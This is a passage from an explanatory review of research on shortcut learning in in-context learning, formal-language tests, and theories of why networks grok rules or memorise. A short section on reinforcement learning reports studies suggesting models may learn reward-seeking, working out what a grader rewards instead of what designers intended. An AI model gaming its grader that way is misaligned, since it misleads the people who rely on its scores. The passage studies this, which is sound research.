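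The researchers gave models four labelled reviews and asked them to classify another as positive or negative. They added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one of the two labels. A model could then predict the label from either the meaning of the review or the trigger. In the test, they added the trigger to reviews with the other label, so relying on the trigger gave a different answer from relying on the meaning. The table shows accuracy on film reviews for OPT, an early family of open language models.

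| Model | Ordinary reviews | With trigger word | With trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy here, and Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The trend was less regular on other data. On product reviews, the trigger sentence lowered OPT-13B's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and that of the smaller OPT models by 49 to 59. GPT-2 base, the smallest model tested, lost little accuracy when the trigger was a word, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews was already near chance.

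When only the examples contained the triggers and the test reviews were unchanged, accuracy usually shifted by less than five points, so the triggers had not simply made the prompts confusing. In prompts with eight examples, putting the trigger in one of them was enough to cause a large drop in accuracy. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a trigger.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, reviewed later research and divided shortcuts into two groups. "Instinctive" shortcuts come from preferences the model already has, such as for common label words or the first option in a list. In one study they cite, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on ciphers that shift each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places, the most common shifts, but less than 3% on every other shift. "Acquired" shortcuts come from patterns in the prompt's examples.

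| Cue in the examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Particular words | A negation word always appears with one label |
| Concepts | Reviews that mention cities are negative, so a new city name suggests "negative" |
| Overlap | A statement that repeats words from a passage seems to follow from it |
| Position | The answer is always near the start of the text |
| Style | One label always goes with old-fashioned English |
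| Other labels or options | One label is more common in the examples, so the model favours it |

The review reports that larger models are often more prone to both kinds of shortcut. One explanation it offers is that larger models are better at learning new pairings of inputs and labels from a prompt, including unintended ones. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the trigger did predict the label in the examples, so a model that used it had learned a real pattern from the prompt, though not the one the researchers wanted it to learn.

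### Formal languages in the prompt

Classifying the sentiment of reviews is a poor test of how much a model learns from the examples in a prompt, because the model has already learned a lot about sentiment in training. Formal languages can use symbols with no useful meaning, so the model has to get more of the rule from the prompt.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a formal definition of learning. A learner receives labelled examples from one distribution, and must then, with high probability, make few errors on inputs from any other distribution over the same set of possible inputs. The definition does not specify how the learner stores what the examples taught it. A language model with examples in its prompt can therefore count as a learner even though its weights stay fixed. Whether it learns a particular task well is then a matter for experiment. (The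 standard definition, known as probably approximately correct learning, draws the test inputs from the same distribution as the examples, so de Wynter's version is more demanding.)

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. Random automata generated the data. For the out-of-distribution tests, de Wynter changed the generating probabilities by up to 0.85. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect learner could reach only about 95% accuracy.

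The table gives the highest accuracy for five of the tasks, averaged over the models, and the number of examples that produced it. The last column gives the best result from a simple conventional method, such as a decision tree or a small neural network.

| Task | Best average | Examples | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Is the number of 0s even? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
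| Do these stack operations produce this string? | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Do these moves lead out of the maze? | 63% | 50 | Not tested |
| Is the second part the reverse of the first? | 61% | 100 | 72% |

The conventional methods had 2,000 training examples, so the comparison favours them. The averages for the stack and reversal tasks also leave out models that ran out of tokens.

Some results support the view that the models were learning from the examples. Accuracy generally rose as de Wynter added examples, and their order made little difference. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy when there were few examples, but with enough examples the models did nearly as well as with real instructions. This fits de Wynter's mathematical argument that fixed instructions matter less as the number of examples grows.

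But the models did not learn reliably. A finite automaton can solve both the "abcabb" task and the maze task, yet the best average accuracy on one was 31 points higher than on the other. On a task that required calculating a vending machine's final balance, the best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped. Accuracy also fell as the test distribution moved away from the examples. The fitted decline was more than three times as steep with chain-of-thought prompts as with examples alone, though it varied widely between models. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, because it relies on statistical regularities in the prompt.

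The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. The decline on shifted data was slight for most kinds of prompt. The gap between tasks is larger, but tasks that the same kind of automaton can solve may differ greatly in difficulty for a transformer, as the length-generalisation experiments showed. De Wynter also excluded reasoning models, which produce their own chain of thought, and expects them to do better but remain brittle. All four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current systems.

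### Predicting from the last few symbols

In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch to find out which rule a model takes from strings in a formal language. Each input contained 10 to 20 strings from one randomly generated automaton with up to 12 states, and the model had to predict every next symbol. They then tested the models on automata that had not appeared in training.

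Transformers did better than the nine other architectures, including LSTMs and newer recurrent networks. Their attention patterns suggested that they relied on short sequences of symbols. When the input ended in "nh", for example, one head attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of "nh". This is an induction head that matches two symbols instead of one. The head did not seem to favour symbols that the automaton had produced from the same state, which a network that had inferred the automaton might do.

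The researchers used total variation distance to compare the transformer's predictions with those of simpler methods. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

| Compared with a 12-layer transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| A small network that combines the frequencies of short sequences | 0.16 |
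| A 3-gram model, which predicts from the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| An algorithm that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| The true automaton | 0.36 |

The transformer was therefore closer to a model that counts short sequences than to the automaton that produced the strings. Such a model can predict many symbols correctly, but it fails when the answer depends on symbols further back. Suppose a language allows "b" only after an even number of "a"s. The strings "aaa" and "aaaa" both end in "aa", but "b" can follow only the second.

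The match was not exact, and the transformers may also have represented part of the automaton. Probes of the transformers were more accurate than probes of the other networks at telling whether two positions corresponded to the same state. Counting short sequences also helps with ordinary text. Language models with 340 million weights predicted text better when Akyürek and colleagues built in heads that do this counting.

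### Examples in the prompt or examples in training

A model may do poorly at learning a language from examples in its prompt because the language is hard for it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 18 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same strings either in the prompt or as training data. The strings came from grammars with nested rules.

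A model can assign a high probability to correct strings without having learned the grammar, because similar but incorrect strings may also become more likely. The researchers therefore changed one symbol in correct strings to make them ungrammatical and tested whether the model gave the originals higher probabilities. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

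With 512 training examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 to 0.78. The models could therefore learn the language, but many did not learn it well from the prompt. Some of the gap may come from the difference in the number of examples, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when the number was the same.

Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar also affected in-context learning more than it affected fine-tuning. In-context learning worked worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in pretraining, in line with the results of Niu and colleagues. A model that had learned only the grammar would do equally well with any symbols.

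Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on related languages, changing between one and five grammar rules. Both methods performed about equally, and did well only on the closest language. Their weaker results on the other languages do not show that either method learned a shortcut, because a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly could also reject strings from a changed one.

### Copying an example or applying the definitions

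*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers. Each prompt contains definitions of endings for made-up words, some examples and a request for a new combination.

| Meaning | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|
| small | dap-il |
| big | trum-or |
| one | fen-um |
| many | pab-nak |
| small, one | gib-il-um |
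| small, many | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud-or-um |
| big, many | wug-? |

The definitions give "-or" for "big" and "-nak" for "many", so the correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "zud-or-um", which also means something big, would answer "wug-or-um" instead. Every prompt uses new words, endings and pairings, so a model cannot answer from stored knowledge of the endings.

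Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two answers:

P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_correct).

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 0.06 and "wug-or-nak" a probability of 0.02, P(copy) is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the two are equally likely under the model.

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70 and mostly copied. Eight had a P(copy) of at most 0.30 and mostly combined the definitions. The other three were in between. The table gives results for seven of the 17. "Ranks first" is the share of prompts on which the correct word was the most likely of the four possible combinations, where guessing would give 25%. "Writes it" is the share on which the model produced the correct word without any options to choose from.

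| Model | P(copy) | Ranks first | Writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

OLMo-2-7B ranked the right word first on most prompts, but when it had to write the word, it often stopped after adding one ending.

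Size alone does not explain the differences, since Pythia-12B copied far more than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, however, larger models copied less, the opposite of the trend Tang and colleagues reported for triggers. The two results may be compatible, because nothing in the examples in the trigger experiments ruled out the unintended rule, while here the definitions show that copying is wrong. A model that makes better use of the prompt could therefore follow triggers more and copy less.

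To find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to selected words. They measured the effect on

m = log p_correct − log p_copied,

which is positive when the model prefers the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the conflicting ending in the closest example ("-um" in the example above) raised m from −2.1 to +2.6. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested value ("many") lowered m from +8.9 to −1.5. Each change reversed the model's preference. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect.

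The models that copied still used the question to retrieve a combination from the prompt, but they could rarely build a new one. Patching in the activation for a different requested value often made Pythia models switch to the matching combination if the prompt already contained an example of it. Without such an example, they produced the required word at most 8% of the time.

### A change before accuracy improves

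Yang and colleagues repeated the blocking test on versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining. They subtracted the effect of blocking the requested value from the effect of blocking the closest ending. The difference is positive when the closest ending has more influence and negative when the requested value does. The table shows when the sign changed and when fitted curves for the model's other abilities crossed chosen thresholds.

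| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| Usually starts its answer with the new word | 11 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt half the time | 224 billion |
| Usually gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 billion |
| The requested value gains more control than the closest ending | 336–630 billion |
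| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts | About 3.6 trillion |

On a second set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens. On both sets, the model had begun to rely more on the question than on the closest example hundreds of billions of tokens before accuracy passed chance. Accuracy would have shown no progress during that time, much as test accuracy did not show the rule forming in the grokking experiments.

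The researchers followed 17 training runs. In the seven that ended with above-chance accuracy, the requested value first gained more control before accuracy passed chance or at the same time, although one run had already passed both points in its first public version. In the other ten, the requested value never kept control. The order was less clear in an older OLMo model, where control wavered until after accuracy had begun to rise. When the prompts used codes instead of word endings, the two changes in OLMo-2-7B came at about the same time. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the task, accuracy sometimes improved first. A model can therefore learn to combine definitions without a long delay.

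### Suppressing copying does not create composition

If a model fails because copying gets in the way of a better method, blocking the copying should bring out the correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2-360M for about a billion tokens, with a penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer whenever they attended to the closest ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the missing combination.

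Another test disrupted 16 induction heads in Pythia-1.4B. The model's success rate on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 66% to 26%, so copying had become weaker. Its success rate on combinations missing from the prompt rose only from 3% to 7%, so copying had not been hiding a working method for producing them.

SmolLM2-1.7B learned to combine endings when 3% of its training text was replaced with artificial documents that defined endings and then asked for combinations of them. After 50 million tokens, the probability of copying, P(copy), had fallen from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model wrote the missing combination on 56% of prompts. With further training, it did so almost every time. Real passages that defined a term and later used it did not have this effect.

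In the smaller SmolLM2 model, practice worked about equally well when every requested combination already appeared on another word in the same document. A model could in principle have answered those questions by copying a matching example. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to repeated practice at answering questions from temporary definitions.

After training on the artificial documents, five larger models all wrote the missing combinations almost perfectly, but they did not improve overall on other tests of combining known parts. A different set of exercises, based on definitions from real documents, taught SmolLM2-1.7B to follow made-up labels. Its accuracy rose by 17.6 points on a question-classification test but did not improve on the word endings.

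Even models that combined definitions well depended on how the text was split into tokens. In a version with real Southern Quechua endings, four Qwen models ranked the correct word first on at least 83% of prompts when each ending was a separate token. In standard spelling, where a token often joined part of an ending to the word before it, the best model did so on only 42%.

### One wrong example among several correct ones

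The word-ending task gives a model definitions that settle the conflict, but other prompts contain only examples, one of which may be wrong. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on two tasks. In one, the model had to work out from solved equations which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for. In the other, it had to learn the meanings of made-up words.

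The researchers then changed one example to follow a different rule. For instance, if the symbol meant addition in the other equations, it might mean multiplication in this one. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. The models still lost accuracy when the prompt contained seven correct examples and one wrong one.

When arithmetic answers changed from right to wrong, most followed the operation in the single wrong example: 81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The position of that example also mattered, although every example provided the same amount of evidence.

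Probes detected both operations in the models' early and middle layers, but a clear preference in the output appeared only in late layers. Jiao and colleagues found some heads that attended too much to certain positions and others, mostly in later layers, that shifted support towards the wrong rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. This suggests that the models had often represented the correct rule but gave too little weight to the majority of examples.

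### Correct examples that make performance worse

Correct examples in a prompt can still cause problems. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the sentiment of film reviews and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" is positive, while "I can't say … that this film is wonderful" is negative. Both are valid examples of sentiment classification.

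Researchers gave models 32 examples and replaced between a quarter and all of them with altered ones. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in several model families, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. In some cases, a model did worse than it had with no examples. Each prompt stated that the task was sentiment analysis, so the task should have been clear.

Qiu and colleagues explain that many negated sentences in a prompt can make reversing the sentiment seem like part of the rule. A model may then reverse the sentiment of reviews that contain no negation. The negated examples would also fit a simple shortcut in which words like "wonderful" go with the label "negative". If the prompt has too few ordinary reviews, correct labels do not rule out this shortcut.

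The researchers found similar effects on logic and mathematics problems when they added irrelevant information to the examples without changing the answers. One problem about counting marbles, for instance, also gave their weight. The losses were generally greater for smaller models, harder problems and prompts with a larger share of altered examples.

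## Why training selects one solution over another

When a lookup table and a rule both fit the training data, the fit alone doesn't determine which one the network learns. In grokking, the network eventually comes to use the rule, while in many in-context learning experiments it ends up relying on memorised tasks. Most explanations involve a trade-off between how well each solution fits the data and how complex it is for the network to represent. They measure this complexity in different ways, and some explain only how long the change takes.

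### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, measure the cost of a solution by the size of its weights. They train networks to minimise

cross-entropy loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and ‖θ‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower the first term by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually take larger weights, which the second term penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a table needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain score and a rule needs only 6. Switching to the rule leaves the first term unchanged and cuts the penalty from 50λ to 18λ.

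A table's norm grows with the training data because nearly every new example needs a new entry, while a rule's norm stays the same because the rule already gives the right answer on new examples. With a handful of examples, the table has the smaller norm. The two norms are equal at some critical dataset size, and above that size weight decay favours the rule. Changing the weight decay strength λ should not move the critical size, because λ penalises both solutions in the same way.

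For generalization to be delayed, the rule must be both more efficient than the table and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed sets of answers, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted how much each set contributed to the output. Grokking appeared when the fully correct set was both more efficient and slower to learn. When it was less efficient, test loss stayed high, and when both sets were learned at the same speed, training and test loss fell together.

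They then measured how large the weights had to be to produce a given score in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They studied memorisation in networks trained on random labels, which no rule can predict, and the rule in networks whose scores came almost entirely from the rotation method. For the same score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the networks that used the rule did not. The weight size needed varied a good deal between seeds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule.

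### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the critical size exists, a network that has grokked should lose the rule when it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the complete addition table until accuracy was 100%, then continued on subsets of different sizes. Final test accuracy fell sharply, from nearly perfect to nearly zero, below a certain subset size. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on final accuracy, as predicted. This is strong evidence for a critical size, because the rule still fitted every remaining example.

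Near the critical training-set size, a network might settle on one solution or on a mixture of the two. A mixture would produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. The researchers ran ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, out of 12,769 possible sums. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allowed semi-grokking but did not require it.

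The main weakness of Varma and colleagues' explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because networks can also grok without it, though usually more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent has a preference similar to weight decay's, but they did not test this. They also don't explain why networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize the training examples.

### Loss and complexity

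Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a process of weighing evidence for the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(M | data) / P(G | data) = [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] × [P(M) / P(G)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose first term is the evidence. If M's loss is lower than G's by ΔL on each training sequence, an ideal learner would add ΔL to the log odds of M over G each time, or N·ΔL after N sequences. Real networks improve more slowly as training goes on, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α).

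The second part is a preference for simplicity. They assume that P(Q) is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program that implements predictor Q. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so they compress each predictor's code and data and use the smallest result. The log odds are then

s = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − C, where C = ln 2 · (K(M)^β − K(G)^β).

The model's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−s)) on M. Of the three fitted parameters, γ sets how much the evidence counts, α sets how quickly further training loses its influence, and β sets how much complexity counts.

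Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these parameters to transformers' predictions at some training times and task diversities, then checked the formula at others. Across 72 maps with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the average R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.97 for linear regression. Average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the task resembling coin flips. The fitted β was smaller for wider networks, which also memorised more.

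Setting s to zero gives the time at which memorising overtakes generalising:

N\* = [C / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With more training tasks, M needs a longer description and has a smaller advantage over G, so C rises and ΔL falls. Because the exponent is also greater than 1, the time to transience should grow faster than linearly with task diversity, and it did. The last two points departed from the curve, which the researchers attribute to the fading effect of their learning-rate schedule.

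The method needs both ideal predictors in advance, and the fit covers only sequences from trained tasks. Program length may also be a poor measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer to learn. A program for parity is very short in most programming languages, yet transformers rarely learn a version that works on longer strings.

### A numerical illustration

The numbers in this table are invented. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula for s becomes s = √N·ΔL − C. A negative s favours the generalising predictor (the rule), and a positive s favours the memorising predictor (the table).

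| Setting | ΔL | C | s at N = 2,500 | s at N = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, many examples | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Arithmetic, very few examples | 0 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| In-context learning, few tasks | 0.1 | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| In-context learning, many tasks | 0.1 | 40 | −35 | −20 |

In arithmetic, both solutions fit the training data, so only their complexity matters and more training does not change which one is preferred. For in-context learning, memorising has a lower loss, and this advantage builds up with training until it outweighs memorising's greater complexity. The switch to memorising comes at N = 10,000 with few tasks and at N = 160,000 with many, so a complexity penalty four times as large delays it sixteenfold.

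Wurgaft and colleagues did not apply their formula to arithmetic, and it would not explain the delay in grokking. With many examples, it favours the rule from the start, but real networks memorise first. The order in which a network learns two solutions therefore depends on more than their complexity.

### How long the change takes

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, concentrate on the length of the delay. If weight decay shrinks the squared norm by a fixed fraction r at each step, the time it takes to fall from V_mem, its value at memorisation, to V_post, its value after grokking, is roughly

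T = (1/r) · ln(V_mem / V_post).

For ordinary gradient descent, r is the learning rate times the weight decay. If r is 0.001 and the squared norm has to fall by a factor of 7.4, the delay is about 2,000 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

In a study of 293 training runs, the delay between memorisation and generalisation was roughly inversely proportional to both weight decay (R² of 0.97) and the learning rate (R² of 0.92). On a version of parity in which the weight norm was larger after generalisation than at memorisation, none of the 15 runs had a delay. But plain gradient descent never grokked at settings where AdamW, a widely used optimiser, did so reliably. A difference in norm is therefore not enough for grokking, and the optimiser must also be able to fit the training data despite the weight decay.

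A similar delay can arise without any competition between a table and a rule. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove this in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Their model has more weights than training examples, so the examples constrain the weights only in some directions. In the other directions, the random starting values do not affect the training error, but they make predictions on new inputs less accurate until weight decay removes them.

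Xu and colleagues prove that the training error becomes small within a time that does not depend on weight decay when weight decay is small. The test error stays high until at least

t₂ = A / (4r),

where A grows with the logarithm of the initial variance of the weights. In their standard experiment, r is 0.0001, so the leftover weights take about 6,900 steps to halve. With a tenth of the weight decay, they take about 69,000. Two-layer neural networks trained to output zero showed similar trends.

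The linear model does not form a lookup table or learn new features, so the proof does not explain how a network learns a rule such as addition by rotation. But it means that a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, like the one in the 293 runs, is not by itself evidence of competing circuits.

### Extending the delay to shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, apply the same formula to shortcuts, with V_sc for the squared norm of the shortcut solution and V_st for that of the solution that uses the intended features:

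T = (1/r) · ln(V_sc / V_st).

They predict that a network keeps the shortcut under weak weight decay, abandons it after a delay under moderate weight decay, and learns poorly under strong weight decay.

Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added coloured borders that matched the class in 95% of training images, then measured accuracy on images without borders.

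| Weight decay | Squared norm during training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Grows, with almost no later decline | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Peaks, then falls by up to 22% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norms followed the expected pattern, but accuracy was highest under weak weight decay, where the network was expected to keep relying on the borders. A larger network fitted the prediction better, with accuracies of 73.9% at a weight decay of 0.01, 78.1% at 0.1 and 74.7% at 1.0. The delay in the main experiment was not inversely proportional to weight decay.

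On bird photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the species, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength tested. Truong and Truong say such failures occur because the norms of the two solutions are not cleanly separated. This limits the theory to cases where someone can measure that separation.

The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. The shortcut has the larger norm in the formal definition but the smaller one in part of the argument for why networks find shortcuts first. If the shortcut has the smaller norm, weight decay should help preserve it. The share of matching borders had a clearer effect than weight decay. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% when half of the borders matched, but 10.2%, about chance, when all of them did.

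### Misaligned low-loss regions

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, start from the solutions available to a network. For any data set D, they define the low-loss region as

R(D) = {θ : loss(θ, D) ≤ threshold}.

A network that has only memorised the training data is inside the region for that data but outside the region for the held-out validation data. It generalises when it enters the overlap between the two. Tian and colleagues argue that the mismatch between the regions is the root cause of grokking, and that weight decay and the learning rate only affect the path a network takes.

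They tested this on addition modulo 97, training on half of the table. A random split often puts a + b in the training set and b + a in the validation set. The researchers instead kept each pair together in the same set. Across ten seeds, validation accuracy stayed low throughout, although the network, the optimiser and the number of examples were the same as in a run that grokked. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.

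Three common indicators of grokking were misleading here:

- Training loss still had the sudden spikes, called slingshots, that earlier research had linked to grokking.
- A few frequencies still stood out in the network's weights, though much less than in a grokked network, which suggested progress that never came.
- The training set was as large as one that had been enough for grokking.

The last result is still compatible with a critical dataset size, because the new split provides less information than a random split with the same number of examples. If a + b and b + a count as one fact, a random half of the table covers about 3,540 of the 4,753 facts, while the symmetric half covers only about 2,380. A network that has not generalised by the end of a run might also still do so much later.

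Because the regions are too large to measure directly, Tian and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As they added data on another arithmetic task, fewer networks only memorised and more generalised without a delay, which suggests that the regions became better aligned. But none of the networks in that experiment grokked. The account also nearly restates the problem, since a network that fits the training data but not the validation data is by definition in only one of the regions.

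### The effect of the learning rule

A learning rule combines a method for working out each neuron's share of the error with an optimiser that uses those shares to update the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared learning rules on addition modulo 31. All the networks that generalised used the same rotation method, but spread it over different numbers of neurons.

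The researchers calculated an effective number of neurons,

n_eff = (Σa_j)² / Σa_j²,

where a_j is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four neurons with norms of 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. With the usual method and the Adam optimiser, a layer of 256 neurons had an effective number of about 154. When every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

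Weight decay explains the difference, because a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough to offset the decay. Smaller circuits left spare neurons, which helped the network learn subtraction in 640 epochs instead of 1,540. Circuits spread across more neurons lost less accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons.

Some learning rules never led to generalisation, including feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, and a rule that kept only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Networks trained with these rules fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues suggest that weight decay normally removes weights that do not affect the training outputs, as in the ridge regression proof, but that a signal other than the true gradient can preserve them. By their measure, the amount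 of such weight averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for rules that generalised and ranged from 26 to 135 for rules that memorised.

### Where the accounts conflict

Circuit efficiency and the delay laws are compatible because Varma and colleagues predict which solution a network ends up with, while Truong and colleagues predict how long the change takes. The strength of weight decay affects the delay, but it did not affect the final solution in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments. Work on learning rules mostly concerns how a network implements a rule it has found, although the runs that never generalised show that the learning rule can also affect whether the network finds one.

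Varma and colleagues argue that networks adopt the rule because of weight decay, while Tian and colleagues consider weight decay secondary. Grokking also happens without weight decay, so efficiency under weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, and the failed learning rules show that weight decay is not always enough. Researchers could test the two accounts on the symmetric split by measuring the weight norm that the table and the rule each need on that training set. If the rule needed a smaller norm and networks still never adopted it, circuit efficiency would have failed to predict the final solution.

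The loss-complexity account is inconsistent with the order in which solutions appear in grokking, but it fits better with circuit efficiency on which solution lasts. Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay can preserve in-context learning, as it did in the image experiments of Singh and colleagues, because the general circuit is more efficient. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, weight decay could act as an extra penalty on memorising.

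### Varied training and strategies that transfer

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers, led by Teun van der Weij, predict that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

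Training on more environments plausibly favors strategies that help in all of them over habits that help in only one. If 1,000 updates are divided equally among ten environments, a habit that helps in only one can get at most 100 reinforcing updates. With 100 environments, it can get at most ten. A strategy that helps in every environment can get all 1,000 in both cases.

In the in-context learning experiments, more varied tasks favoured the general method that the researchers wanted. In RL, however, one strategy that works on almost every task is to work out what the grader will reward, which may differ from what the designers intended. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare.

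Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of a model from later in RL training sided more with its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this result with Olmo 3, an open language model, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models after different amounts of RL, so neither tests whether more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

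## Detecting shortcuts from a model's outputs

People who use a trained network can rarely find out why training selected its solution, so they judge the network by its answers. They usually check its accuracy on held-out examples, but a shortcut can be hard to catch this way even when it makes occasional errors on them.

### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of the inputs. It passes n random tests with probability

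(1 − e)ⁿ.

To catch it with 95% probability, a tester has to bring this down to 0.05, which takes roughly 3/e tests.

| Shortcut | Error rate e | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bracket shortcut, on random strings of length 10 | 2.7% | About 110 |
| Any rule that errs once in 10,000 inputs | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| A parity network that errs whenever a random 100-bit string has 70 or more 1s | 0.004% | About 75,000 |
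| Counting brackets, when no test string has equal counts in an unbalanced order | 0 | No number is enough |

A tester also has to recognise when a wrong answer is evidence of a shortcut, because a few wrong answers can look like occasional errors in a network that has learned the right rule.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use the same expression to prove a standard guarantee. If a rule takes k bits to describe and fits n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on further examples from the same source is at most

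(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples has an error rate below 0.7% on new examples from the same source. This guarantee applies equally to a shortcut and the intended rule, and it doesn't extend to examples from other sources.

### Planting a cue and then breaking it

A better test uses inputs on which the intended rule and a particular shortcut give different answers. The unbalanced strings of Li and colleagues do this for counting, and the copying measure P(copy) does it for made-up words. The relative distance to ideal predictors applies the same idea to probabilities. Tests on longer strings can reveal a failure, but they do not usually identify the wrong rule behind it.

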